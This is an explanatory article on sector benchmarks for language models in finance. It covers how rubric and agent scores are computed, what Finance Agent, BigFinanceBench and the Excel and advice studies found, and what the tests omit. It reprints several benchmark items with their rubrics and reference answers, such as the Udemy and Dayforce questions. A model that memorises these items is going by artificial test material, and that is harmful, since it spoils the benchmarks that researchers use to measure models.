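# Domain-specific LLM benchmarks for finance, medicine and e-commerce: what they measure and why building them is costly

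## What a sector benchmark consists of and how a score arises

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring the results. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with one another and with earlier versions. A sector benchmark draws its tasks from one field of work. In finance, a task might be to work out a company's growth from its published accounts; in medicine, to answer a patient who describes a symptom; and in e-commerce, to find and order a product in an online shop.

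The best-known tests are general. MMLU (2020) tests broad academic knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GPQA does the same for graduate-level science. These tests measure real knowledge but leave out much of what makes professional work hard. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) argue in *PRBench*, a benchmark for finance and law, that academic tests give only a limited view of work that requires judgment and an understanding of context. Anjum, Arshad and colleagues (2025) describe a "last mile problem" in *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models*, citing GPT-4's low accuracy on questions about company filings. GPT-4 is now an old model, but in the more recent *FINESSE-Bench* (2026), several models with strong results on standard public benchmarks did notably worse on exam-style and trading tasks.

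Part of the gap arises because requests at work often leave out important details. In one task from *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of healthcare and finance work, the model receives 13 files and must say whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. The request does not mention that someone entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. A general test could check whether a model knows how many cents make a rand, but it would not check whether the model looks for a unit error that the request doesn't mention.

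Sector benchmarks also have gaps. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares public benchmarks with the 41 broad work activities in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and finds that they cover only 24. Negotiating and coaching staff, both common in banks, are among the activities missing.

### One item from question to score

An *item* is one test question or task together with everything needed to grade it. The example in this section comes from *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a set of 928 items on financial research. Its 52 authors were mostly current and former investment bankers and private-equity investors.

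The item concerns Udemy, which sells online courses. Its business division reports annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its running subscriptions) and a retention rate (the share of that revenue that existing customers still bring in a year later). The model has to calculate the percentage by which recurring revenue would grow by the third quarter of 2026 if retention moved to the rate Udemy reports for large customers and new customers added $25 million. The *reference answer*, the one counted as correct, is 1.74%.

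The score comes from a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached. A grader checks each *criterion* separately and marks it as met or not met.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recurring revenue in the third quarter of 2025 is $527.20 million | 1 |
| Retention among large customers is 97% | 3 |
| Method: multiply the revenue by the large-customer rate | 2 |
| Retained revenue is $511.38 million | 5 |
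| New customers add $25 million | 1 |
| Method: add the new revenue to the retained revenue | 2 |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is $536.38 million | 5 |
| The increase is $9.18 million | 3 |
| The increase is 1.74% | 10 |
| Total | 32 |

The model receives the question and four tools: a web search, a search of the US regulator's company filings database, a function that opens a web page, and a calculator that runs short programs. It can take at most 50 steps. In one run that Wang and colleagues print in full, Claude Opus 4.7 found the 97% in its first search results. After failing twice to open pages from Udemy, it found the press release with the $527.2 million in the regulator's database. It then did a few lines of arithmetic and submitted 1.74%.

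Two *LLM judges*, language models that grade another model's answer, then graded the record of the run against the rubric. Both gave all 32 points. An agent that did everything correctly until the final division would have scored 22 points, or 69%. One that used the 93% retention rate for all customers, which appeared in the same search results, would have reported a fall in revenue and scored about 4 points.

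Wang and colleagues ran every model three times on every question and averaged the scores over the two judges, then over the three runs, then over the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 58.8% each. When only the final number counted, the same runs gave 41.5% and 44.3%. Both sets of figures are correct, but they are easy to confuse when they aren't labeled.

### Three task formats

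In the oldest format, every question has a fixed answer, which may be an option in a multiple-choice list, a number, or a label such as "positive" for the tone of a news story. A short program compares the model's answer with the reference answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes grading by program as fast, cheap, objective and easy to repeat. However, the program can mark a correct answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected form. Fixed answers show whether the model reaches the right result on a clearly posed question, but not how it got there, and guessing among four options scores 25% on average. An exam question that lists all the symptoms also cannot test whether the model would have asked about them. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments' AI measurement bodies,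 warns that the decision to automate grading can lead designers to test whatever a machine can easily score.

In the second format, questions are open-ended and answers are graded against a rubric instead of a single correct answer. One finance item in Akyürek and colleagues' collection is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets after a bond market shock without selling assets in a hurry. Good answers can vary, but the heaviest criteria, at ten points each, include a correct definition of the liquidity ratio and at least three numerical early-warning signs. With the rubric, graders can check what an answer contains, what it omits and whether it includes something harmful. They can't credit anything the rubric writers failed to list, so a sound answer that takes an unusual route may lose points. To limit that, Wang and colleagues told their rubric writers to include a step only if at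 least 95 of 100 finance experts would agree that it belongs in a perfect answer. The grader is nearly always an LLM judge, whose reliability is a separate issue.

The third format tests an *agent*, a language model that works in steps and can call tools such as a search engine or a calculator. The *harness* is the software that supplies the tools, limits and instructions during the test. Many agent tasks run in a *sandbox*, a closed and frozen copy of an environment, such as a simulated shop with a fixed catalogue. Finley and colleagues run each of their 130 tasks in a sandbox with the client's files, a terminal and a file editor but no web access, and allow up to six hours per attempt.

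In agent tasks, a grader can check what the agent did against what it said. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For a shop, a grader can check whether the order went through, which a confirmation page alone does not prove. Repeated runs also matter more for agent tasks. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, which is poor for a system that deals with customers.

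An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examine APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work whose harness offers 79 tools, and suspect that models would do better with fewer. Adding a tool can lower a score. When Akyürek and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro web search, its score on their harder finance questions fell from 0.27 to 0.21. Brand and Burnham also note that in all three work-like benchmarks they reviewed, the model gets one request and delivers one result, without clients who change their minds midway or a background of company policy and strategy. They conclude that high scores would show that people can delegate well-defined tasks, which falls well short of automating a profession.

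### The rubric formula and negative points

Most rubric scores follow one formula. For a single answer,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the points of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points in the rubric}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all items. Many rubrics also contain criteria with negative points, which describe things a good answer should not do. A negative criterion lowers the numerator when an answer meets it and never enters the denominator.

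Suppose a customer wants a charger for a particular laptop for under €40. A hypothetical rubric gives an answer 5 points for naming a charger that fits and 3 points for giving a price within the budget, and deducts 4 points for promising a delivery date that the shop has not confirmed. The maximum score is 8 points, which an answer gets by meeting the first two criteria and avoiding the third.

| Answer | Fits (+5) | Within budget (+3) | Unconfirmed promise (−4) | Score |
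|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | not met | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| B | met | not met | met | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| C | not met | not met | met | −4/8 = −0.50 |

The three answers' scores average 0.21. Akyürek and colleagues would report that figure, because they allow negative scores for single answers and raise only a negative overall average to zero. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, follows the same rule, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Gumus (2026) uses HealthBench's formula in *EvidenceAgentBench*, a test of agents that search the medical literature, but raises each negative score to zero before averaging, which gives an average of 0.38 for the same three answers.

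The wording of a criterion also affects the score. If the third criterion awarded +4 for making no unconfirmed promise, the maximum would rise to 12 and the average to 0.47, although the answers are the same. Akyürek and colleagues remove this problem with a second formula that measures each answer from the lowest score its rubric allows. Few readers will check which formula produced a headline score, so they should at least not compare scores across benchmarks.

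The size of a penalty reflects how harmful an error is judged to be. Gumus awards a total of five points for the correct direction and size of a treatment's effect, which are the core of a correct answer, but deducts six for a source that the agent invented or never retrieved.

Some authors use neither weights nor partial credit. Finley and colleagues count an attempt as a pass only if it meets every criterion, of which a typical healthcare rubric has nearly 50. On their September 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough to pass, the same attempts would score 62.4% and 58.3%. The reason for the stricter rule is that, when criteria are unweighted, an attempt can miss the decisive one and still meet 90% of them.

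### What a reader needs besides the score

A *held-out test set* consists of items that a benchmark's developers keep private to protect against contamination, the leak of test items into training data. Wang and colleagues published 50 of their 928 items and withheld the rest. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 questions on the work of junior analysts, split into a public part, a private part for validation and a held-out part. This secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking most of the questions for mistakes.

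A *human baseline* is the score that people, usually professionals, reach on the same items. Without one, it is hard to tell whether 58.8% is poor or close to what a good analyst would score. Many benchmarks lack one. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that read both images and text, and found a human baseline in 49, only one of which stated a time limit for the people tested. Some authors instead give working times, such as the two-hour average that Brand and Burnham list for APEX-Agents, which indicate how big a task is but not how often professionals get it right.

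Every score also has a *statistical error*, because the items are only a sample of possible questions and a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model passes half of 65 pass-or-fail items, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points. With 928 items, it is about 3 points. Gumus, with 65 questions, found average scores between 0.839 and 0.895 for four agents and could not rank any two of them. The top three models in Wang and colleagues' table are within 0.3 points of each other, with margins of up to 2.3 points, so their scores don't show which of them is better on that measure.

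### From exam questions to agents

The early sector benchmarks used tasks that were easy to grade. In medicine, these were questions from licensing exams. In finance, models labelled the tone of texts or, from 2021, did arithmetic on tables and passages from earnings reports. FinanceBench followed in 2023 with questions about company filings.

Expert rubrics came into large-scale use in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop HealthBench's conversations and their grading. In November, Akyürek and colleagues published 1,100 finance and law tasks with 19,356 criteria. Agent tests also spread that year. One had 300 tasks in a simulated patient-record system, and another had agents search company filings. By late 2026, these formats had begun to merge. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes medical agent testing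 in which a program checks the final state of the patient record and a rubric covers the reasoning and documentation.

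## Finance: research on company filings and valuation

Companies whose shares trade on US stock exchanges must file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them in a free database, EDGAR. The annual report (form 10-K) and the quarterly report (form 10-Q) follow a standard layout. Companies use form 8-K to announce a single event, such as new results or a merger. Analysts use these filings to judge how a company is doing and what it is worth. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, experts at banks and hedge funds described research on filings as the one task that nearly all financial analysts share.

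Early benchmarks gave the model the text it needed to answer each question. FinQA (2021), for example, paired each arithmetic question with the earnings report excerpt that contained the figures. FinanceBench (2023) tested whether a model could extract a short answer from a company's filings, and FinBen (2024) combined many kinds of financial language tasks in one suite. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually pair a question with a single input, such as one page or one filing. This format leaves out an analyst's first job, deciding which document and period to use.

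Vals AI's first Finance Agent benchmark (2025), developed with Stanford researchers and a large bank, included that job. It had 537 questions, and agents could search EDGAR and the web and query long documents. One question was by what percentage the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. The expert who wrote it found the two annual reports in EDGAR and the table of share purchases in each, and then needed only simple arithmetic. The October to December totals were 5,477,608 shares in 2023 and 1,165,827 in 2024, a fall of 79%.

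Scores on these questions rose quickly. OpenAI's o3 reached 48.3% at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later led with 55.3%, according to Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*, and by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.37%. At the start of 2026, however, Vals AI replaced relative dates in many questions with fixed ones, switched to another search engine, changed the agent's instructions and brought in a newer LLM judge. It then reran all the models, so only scores from after these changes are comparable with one another.

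### Finance Agent v2

By June 2026 Vals AI had moved to a harder version, Finance Agent v2. Its 927 questions require the depth of analysis expected of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. Vals AI has published 27 of them, offers 450 for license and keeps 450 private, and all reported scores come from the private set. Version 1.1 had 50 public questions, 150 for license and 337 private.

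The harness has six tools: EDGAR search, web search, a web page reader, a function that answers queries about pages already fetched, a calculator and a share price history. The calculator and the price history are new in v2. An agent has two hours per question and scores zero if it hasn't answered by then. Vals AI timed current models and set the limit comfortably above what they needed, so it should rarely affect a result.

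Version 1.1 had separate categories for simple retrieval, such as looking up one quarter's revenue, and models did best on those. Vals AI also replaced these categories with nine that follow analysts' actual work.

| Category | Example of a task | Best score, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General qualitative analysis | Compare how Walmart, Costco and Target divide money between investment, dividends, share purchases and debt | above 70% |
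| General quantitative analysis | Calculate the difference in how long Home Depot and Lowe's hold their stock | above 70% |
| Earnings analysis | Compare Rapid7's quarterly results with its own earlier forecasts | above 70% |
| Disclosure analysis | Track changes in how Boeing reported its divisions over three years | mid-60s |
| Market analysis | Measure how Sun Communities' shares moved after it announced the sale of its marinas | mid-60s |
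| Adjustments | Reconcile Honeywell's official operating income with its segment profit | 45–50% |
| Comparables | Rank large US banks by how far their capital exceeds the regulatory minimum | 45–50% |
| Precedents | Find the prices paid in recent takeovers of industrial distributors and rank them relative to earnings | low 20s |
| Financial modelling | Assess whether Ralph Lauren could justify buying Capri under given assumptions | low 20s |

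Gemini 3.5 Flash led in June with 57.86%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (56.31%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (53.92%). These scores include partial credit, but an answer that misses a fact marked as essential scores zero. When an answer had to pass every check, no model reached 46%. No model led in all nine categories, and none scored above 23% in modelling or precedents.

Part of the difficulty of modelling comes from how valuations work. In a discounted cash flow valuation, a company is worth the sum of the cash it will generate in future, with each year's amount reduced because the money arrives later. If cash flow will be $C$ next year and then grow at a constant rate $g$ forever, and investors require a yearly return of $r$, the value is

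$$V = \frac{C}{r-g}$$

A company that will generate $100 million next year and grow by 3% a year is worth $1,667 million at a required return of 9% and $2,000 million at 8%. Lowering the required return by one percentage point raises the valuation by a fifth, so an agent can follow the right method and still end up far from the reference answer.

Vals AI compared two models on one question of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns to collect market data, read two filings, extract the inputs and run the calculations, several at a time. It passed most checks. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns and spent 27 of them running calculations one at a time. Its figures were close to the reference values but outside the permitted margin, which is tighter than in v1.1, and it scored zero on most checks. Across the benchmark, stronger models used a larger share of their tool calls on the calculator,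 after they had found the right source, while weaker models used more of theirs on searches that found nothing useful.

Some lost points reflect a problem with the question more than a weakness in the model. One published question was whether Centene, a health insurer, had to pay rebates to customers for 2025 or 2020 and, if not, in which year it came closer. US insurers owe these rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on care, depending on the type of plan. The model gave Centene's company-wide share of premiums spent on care as 91.9% for 2025 and 86.2% for 2020, and correctly picked 2020 as the closer year. It also explained that the rule applies state by state and plan by plan, so Centene had owed rebates in both years even though its overall share was above the minimum. It cited a news report of $87.5 million in rebates to customers in Missouri.

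That answer scored 60 out of 100 and failed two checks, which required it to state that Centene owed no rebate in 2020 or 2025. Vals AI's design rules require a single correct answer with no competing interpretations, but this reference answer is correct only if one counts Centene as a single nationwide plan. The model's answer looks better informed than the rubric. It's unclear from one example how common such items are, and outsiders can inspect only 27 of the 927.

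By November 19, 2026, the top score had risen to 69.47%, almost 12 points above the June record. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved it on version 2.1, at $4.83 per question, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*. Gemini 4 Neon followed with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test, since the version number also changed.

### BigFinanceBench and the Dayforce question

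BigFinanceBench, the source of the Udemy example in the previous section, covers similar topics but gives credit for each step of the work. Its 928 questions have 15,656 grading criteria, about 17 per question, worth 36,241 points in total. Rogo, which led the project and sells AI to financial firms, classifies 374 of the questions as specialised work such as takeovers, valuation and executive pay, 301 as calculating business metrics, 137 as reading financial statements and 116 as forecasts and scenarios.

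One of the harder items concerns Dayforce, which sells payroll and personnel software. The user asks whether the company's adjusted EBIT for last year is overstated if capitalised software is treated as a real cost, and by how much. EBIT, or earnings before interest and taxes, measures operating profit. Many companies also publish an adjusted version that excludes costs management considers unrepresentative.

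Capitalised software makes the question tricky. When a company pays engineers to build software it will use for years, accounting rules let it record some of that spending as an asset instead of an immediate expense. The cost then reduces profit in yearly portions, called amortisation. To answer the question, an agent has to find out whether management's figure still includes this amortisation.

The first step is to rebuild that figure from Dayforce's filings for 2024:

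| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| EBIT under US accounting rules | 104.1 |
| Employee pay in shares, added back | 156.6 |
| Amortisation, added back | 120.0 |
| Other items, added back | 29.8 |
| Adjusted EBIT | 410.5 |

The next step is to find out what the $120.0 million contains. It could be only amortisation from acquisitions, which is unrelated to Dayforce's own software. The rubric gives credit for recognising that this needs another search. The filings show that $70.7 million of the total is amortisation of capitalised software. Management had therefore removed the yearly portions too, and the adjusted figure contained none of the capitalised cost. Adjusted EBIT was overstated by the $90.1 million that Dayforce spent on capitalised software that year, and subtracting it lowers the figure from $410.5 million to $320.4 million.

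If management had left the $70.7 million in as a cost, subtracting the full $90.1 million would have counted part of the expense twice, and the right correction would have been only $19.4 million. An agent that subtracts $90.1 million without checking gets the correct final answer by luck. A grader who looks only at the final number can't tell it from an agent that checked, but many of the rubric's 30 criteria and 91 points are for the intermediate steps.

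The item also has an ambiguous date. Wang and colleagues told their question writers to tie every question to a fixed date, but this one refers to "last year", and only the rubric specifies that this means 2024. An agent that takes it to mean 2025 would look up the wrong filings.

Rubric scores averaged about 16 points higher than final-answer accuracy across the ten models tested. The two measures mostly rank the models alike, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.7 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on final answers and 2.3 points lower on the rubric. Rogo attributes this to the Pro model often giving a confident answer without completing the steps. Someone who needs a figure that a colleague can check might therefore prefer Flash, even though it gets fewer final answers right. These scores don't measure how much of an analyst's ordinary work a model can do, because the authors selected questions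 that existing agents got wrong.

### Most differences arise before the calculation

Wang and colleagues sorted the criteria into stages by their opening verb. Criteria that begin with words such as "identifies" belong to retrieval, or finding a value in a source. "Defines" marks the choice of a formula or method, and "calculates" marks the arithmetic. Calculation accounts for 63.2% of all points, and models at first appear to do worst on it.

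That impression is misleading, because a model that starts with the wrong revenue figure will also get the growth rate wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore looked separately at runs in which the model had earned every point for retrieval and definition. They used only questions with criteria at all three stages, and left out GPT-5.4 Mini, which rarely earned all those points and calculated unusually badly when it did.

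| Model | Overall rubric score | Runs with a clean setup | Calculation score in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 440 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 368 | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 444 | 86.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.9% | 395 | 86.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.3% | 281 | 86.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2% | 332 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 282 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 181 | 84.1% |
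| Gemma 4 31B | 34.7% | 186 | 84.1% |

The overall scores differ by 24 points, but the calculation scores after a clean setup differ by less than 4. The models differ much more in how often they reach a clean setup, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about two and a half times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One objection is that weaker models may reach a clean setup only on easy questions, where the arithmetic is easy too. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues fitted the equation

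$$C_{mqt} = \alpha_q + \beta_m + \epsilon_{mqt}$$

Here $C_{mqt}$ is the calculation score of model $m$ on question $q$ in run $t$, $\alpha_q$ is the baseline for question $q$, $\beta_m$ measures how far model $m$ is above or below the others on the same questions, and $\epsilon_{mqt}$ is the residual. The gap between the best and worst model grew slightly, to 5.1 points. The gap between the baselines of an easy question (90th percentile) and a hard one (10th percentile) was much larger, at 49.7 points.

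The equation can't remove every bias. When a weak model sets up a hard question correctly, its performance in that run may be unusually good overall, including its arithmetic. Wang and colleagues call the analysis descriptive and make no causal claim. Still, the difference of 24 points against 5 is so large that this effect probably doesn't explain all of it.

A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with finance. In about a third of their runs, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash used up their 50 steps without submitting an answer. Gemma 4 31B ended 83% of its runs by writing an answer without a tool call, which Wang and colleagues interpret as answering from memory. More steps or firmer instructions might narrow the gap.

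The top half of the models scored 6 to 9 points lower on questions that needed an 8-K (an announcement of a single event) than on those that needed a 10-K (an annual report), probably because 8-Ks have a less uniform layout.

The three leading models scored almost the same overall, but their strengths differed. GPT-5.5 did best on takeovers and on how companies finance themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on financial statements, and Claude Opus 4.7 on private capital and forecasts. A simple rule that picks a model by the type of work and the type of source would have scored 4.5 points more than the best single model. Rogo, which has a commercial interest in the advice, recommends that firms switch between models. It puts the cost of a task at about $1.26 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.02 with a cheaper model.

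### Building a financial model in Excel

The questions so far have numbers or short texts as answers, but junior bankers also spend much of their time building financial models, which are workbooks in which formulas link a company's forecasts, accounts and valuation. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* has 103 modeling tasks that would each take an expert at least five hours. One task is public, 51 are available for license and 51 are private.

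In one task, the agent plays an associate at a private-equity firm that has just received a software company's customer data. It must build four linked sheets that show, month by month, how much revenue came from new customers, how much existing customers added or cut, and how much the company lost when customers left. Switches on the first sheet must let a user exclude any product or region, and the totals on different sheets must agree. Other tasks include valuations, mergers and leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer pays for a company largely with borrowed money.

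Agents do each task twice. In template mode, they fill in the expert's workbook with its values and formulas removed, and a program counts how many cells match the original. In scratch mode, they start with an empty workbook, and an LLM judge checks whether the numbers are right, whether formulas refer to the right inputs, and whether the presentation follows banking conventions, such as blue for figures typed in by hand. Before grading, Excel recalculates every formula.

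On October 20, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.67%. In scratch mode, it passed 89% of the formula checks and 81% of the presentation checks, but only 64% of the number checks. Nearly all the other models show the same pattern. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even when one of those cells contains a wrong value, and that error then spreads to every cell that depends on it.

Longer chains of dependent steps are therefore more likely to contain an error. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 dependent steps without an error in about 67% of cases, and 50 steps in about 36%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% on both buyout models and discounted cash flow models, where most cells form one long chain. It scored 87% on summaries of supplied data, where a mistake usually affects only its own part of the sheet.

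These results fit the BigFinanceBench finding that errors often start with the inputs, although the causes differ somewhat. Most Excel tasks include the necessary files, so wrong values usually occur because the agent misread or mishandled the data, and less often because it failed to find a source.

The overall score averages two tests, one with a template and one from scratch. The strongest models do better with the template. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 80.8% with it and 72.6% without. Most others do better from scratch, including Grok 4.5, which scored 67.3% that way and only 38.3% with the template. According to Vals AI, this is because template mode requires an exact match with the expert's layout as well as correct financial content. A buyer who needs a workable financial model but not a particular layout could look at the scratch scores alone, where the gap between the leading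 and mid-ranked models is much smaller.

The breakdown by type of check is safer for comparing types of check than for ranking models. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the highest pass rate of any model for numbers, 69%, and rates above 80% for formulas and presentation, yet its scratch score is 53.5%. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the breakdown must cover different tasks or weight them differently.

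Price and quality are only loosely related. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $15.93 per task, while GPT-6 Luna scored 68.52% at $0.14 per task. Vals AI warns that even high-scoring work is substantial but incomplete and not ready for a client. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with v1.1, which uses a newer judge.

### What these benchmarks leave out

Finance Agent and BigFinanceBench almost entirely cover companies that file in the United States. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their items mostly concern US-listed companies and use English-language sources. A company listed only in Frankfurt or Tokyo files elsewhere, often in another language and under other accounting rules. The Dayforce question, for instance, depends on how US rules treat the cost of software, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model can handle European or Japanese accounts.

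Private companies are also largely missing, because most publish no comparable filings. A buyer works from a data room, a collection of confidential documents that the seller provides. The Excel tasks include buyouts and data-room summaries, but they test how well an agent builds a model from the supplied figures more than whether it notices contradictions in those figures.

*DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) tests that more directly, with 21 private-equity and investment-banking tasks that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each task comes with a data room of about 19 files, some of which conflict, and a rubric of about 84 criteria. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, but the top four setups were too close to rank. The leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, and they failed to act on evidence they had found that should have changed the decision.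 Because there are only 21 tasks, the exact percentages deserve less weight than these observations. Each model also ran in its own harness, so the ranking reflects the model and harness together.

Analysts at large firms usually start from paid databases of figures already extracted and standardised from thousands of filings, rather than from a web search. The agents in BigFinanceBench have only public sources. With a good database, they would probably make fewer mistakes in retrieval, the stage that accounts for much of the difference between models. A bank with such a database might therefore find that cheaper models perform closer to the leading ones than the public rankings suggest.

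Agents in BigFinanceBench cannot ask a client or a manager for information, so Wang and colleagues had to write every non-obvious assumption into the question, such as the $25 million from new customers in the Udemy example. At work, an analyst would have to propose and defend that figure, or ask for it. Wang and colleagues also excluded questions of opinion, because every item needed an answer that any expert using a sound method would reach. That makes grading possible, but it leaves out the question a valuation usually helps answer, which is whether to buy the company at the asking price.

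## Finance: advice to individual investors

Individual investors mostly ask questions on which competent experts can disagree, such as how to invest their savings, and BigFinanceBench leaves such questions out. Many of them now ask chatbots. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about half of US and UK adults reported using LLMs for financial guidance.

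Advice to individual investors is harder to test than research on company filings because the right portfolio depends on the client, whereas a company's growth rate is the same for every reader. Results also take years to arrive and depend partly on luck, such as whether the market rises, so they don't reliably show whether the advice was careful or reckless. Regulators judge advice by whether it suited the client rather than by how much it earned.

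### Suitability and its two halves

*Suitability* is the legal and professional standard that financial advice must fit the client's aims, means and tolerance for loss. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, stress that it covers both willingness and capacity to bear risk. Willingness is how much loss a client will accept for the chance of a higher return. Capacity depends on circumstances such as income, savings, debts and when the client will need the money.

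Maria and Daniel are hypothetical clients, both aged 40, who each earn $60,000 a year and say they would take average risks for average returns. Maria has $200,000 invested for her retirement in 25 years, plus a separate emergency fund. Daniel has $40,000, which he needs for a deposit on a house in two years.

Suppose an adviser takes "average risks" to mean 60% stocks for both Maria and Daniel. If stocks then fall by 40% and everything else holds its value, each portfolio loses 24%. Maria loses $48,000 but has 25 years to recover. Daniel has $30,400 left and probably can't buy the house.

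A simple way to respect both halves of suitability is to let the lower limit decide:

$$s = \min\left(w,\ \frac{L}{d}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the share of savings in stocks, $w$ is the share that matches the client's willingness, $L$ is the largest fraction of savings the client can afford to lose, and $d$ is the fall in stock prices the adviser wants to prepare for. If $d$ is 40% and Daniel can afford to lose 5%, his limit is 12.5% in stocks. If Maria can afford to lose 30%, her capacity would allow 75%, but her willingness limits her to 60%.

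Another adviser might prepare for a 50% fall, which would lower Daniel's limit to 10% and leave Maria's at 60%. The exact percentages are debatable, but a suitable answer has to recommend a much smaller share in stocks for Daniel than for Maria, and explain that he will need his money soon and can't afford to lose much of it.

### Which client details affect the advice

When there is no correct portfolio to compare advice with, one way to test the advice is to check which facts about the client change it. Ross and Lo generated 1,000 fictional clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance, investment timeline and other attributes. Four OpenAI models divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. The attributes all varied at once but almost independently, so that older clients, for example, were no richer than younger ones. Ross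 and Lo could therefore use statistics to separate the effect of each attribute on the advice.

For each type of investment, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the LLM's allocation from the client's profile. They then calculated each attribute's share $s_j$ of the total predictive weight and combined the shares into a concentration index:

$$FC = \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j^2$$

The index is 1 if a single attribute determines the allocation and $1/k$ if all $k$ attributes count equally. Stated risk tolerance had a share of 88.2% in GPT-4o's stock allocations. The square of that share is 0.78, which makes up nearly all of the index. Maria and Daniel would probably have received similar portfolios.

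The GPT-5.4 models used more of the profile. Risk tolerance accounted for 54% to 69% of the weight in their stock allocations. In the largest model's cash allocations, the client's liquid assets, which are part of capacity, had the most weight, but only 30%. Searching the web before each recommendation didn't solve the problem. It spread each client's money more widely but made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike between clients. For the largest model, the average similarity between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

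This test assumes that no correct rule could depend almost entirely on one attribute, which some economists would dispute. Ross and Lo cite Fieberg and colleagues, who saw the same reliance on risk tolerance in a wider set of models and considered it broadly in line with portfolio theory. The index also ignores the direction of an effect, so a model that wrongly gave Daniel more stocks because of his short timeline would get a better index.

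In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) described each of 100 real households eleven times to each of seven newer models, changing only the household's answer, on a scale from 0 to 10, about its willingness to take financial risks. Raising the answer from 0 to 10 increased the recommended stock share by 48 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, whatever its age or wealth.

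### The same client asked twice

Relying heavily on one answer is risky if people don't answer consistently. In a US survey, 3,712 people reported in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, choosing from four options. In 2009, 41% chose a different option than in 2007. Bakshi and colleagues selected 800 of these households and asked each model for advice with the 2007 answer and with the 2009 answer, keeping all other facts at their 2007 values.

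| Model | Average change in stock share, all households | Change when the answer differed | Change when the same prompt was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

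Repeating an identical prompt changed the advice very little, so nearly all of the variation came from the client's answer. That answer changed the advice about twice as much for clients under 40 as for those over 60, partly because the models recommend a low share of stocks to older clients whatever they answer.

Some movement is reasonable, because the answer does contain information. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues use a formula from the statistics of questionnaires. It treats an answer $x$ as the client's true attitude plus random noise, and estimates the attitude as

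$$\hat{t} = m + \lambda (x - m), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

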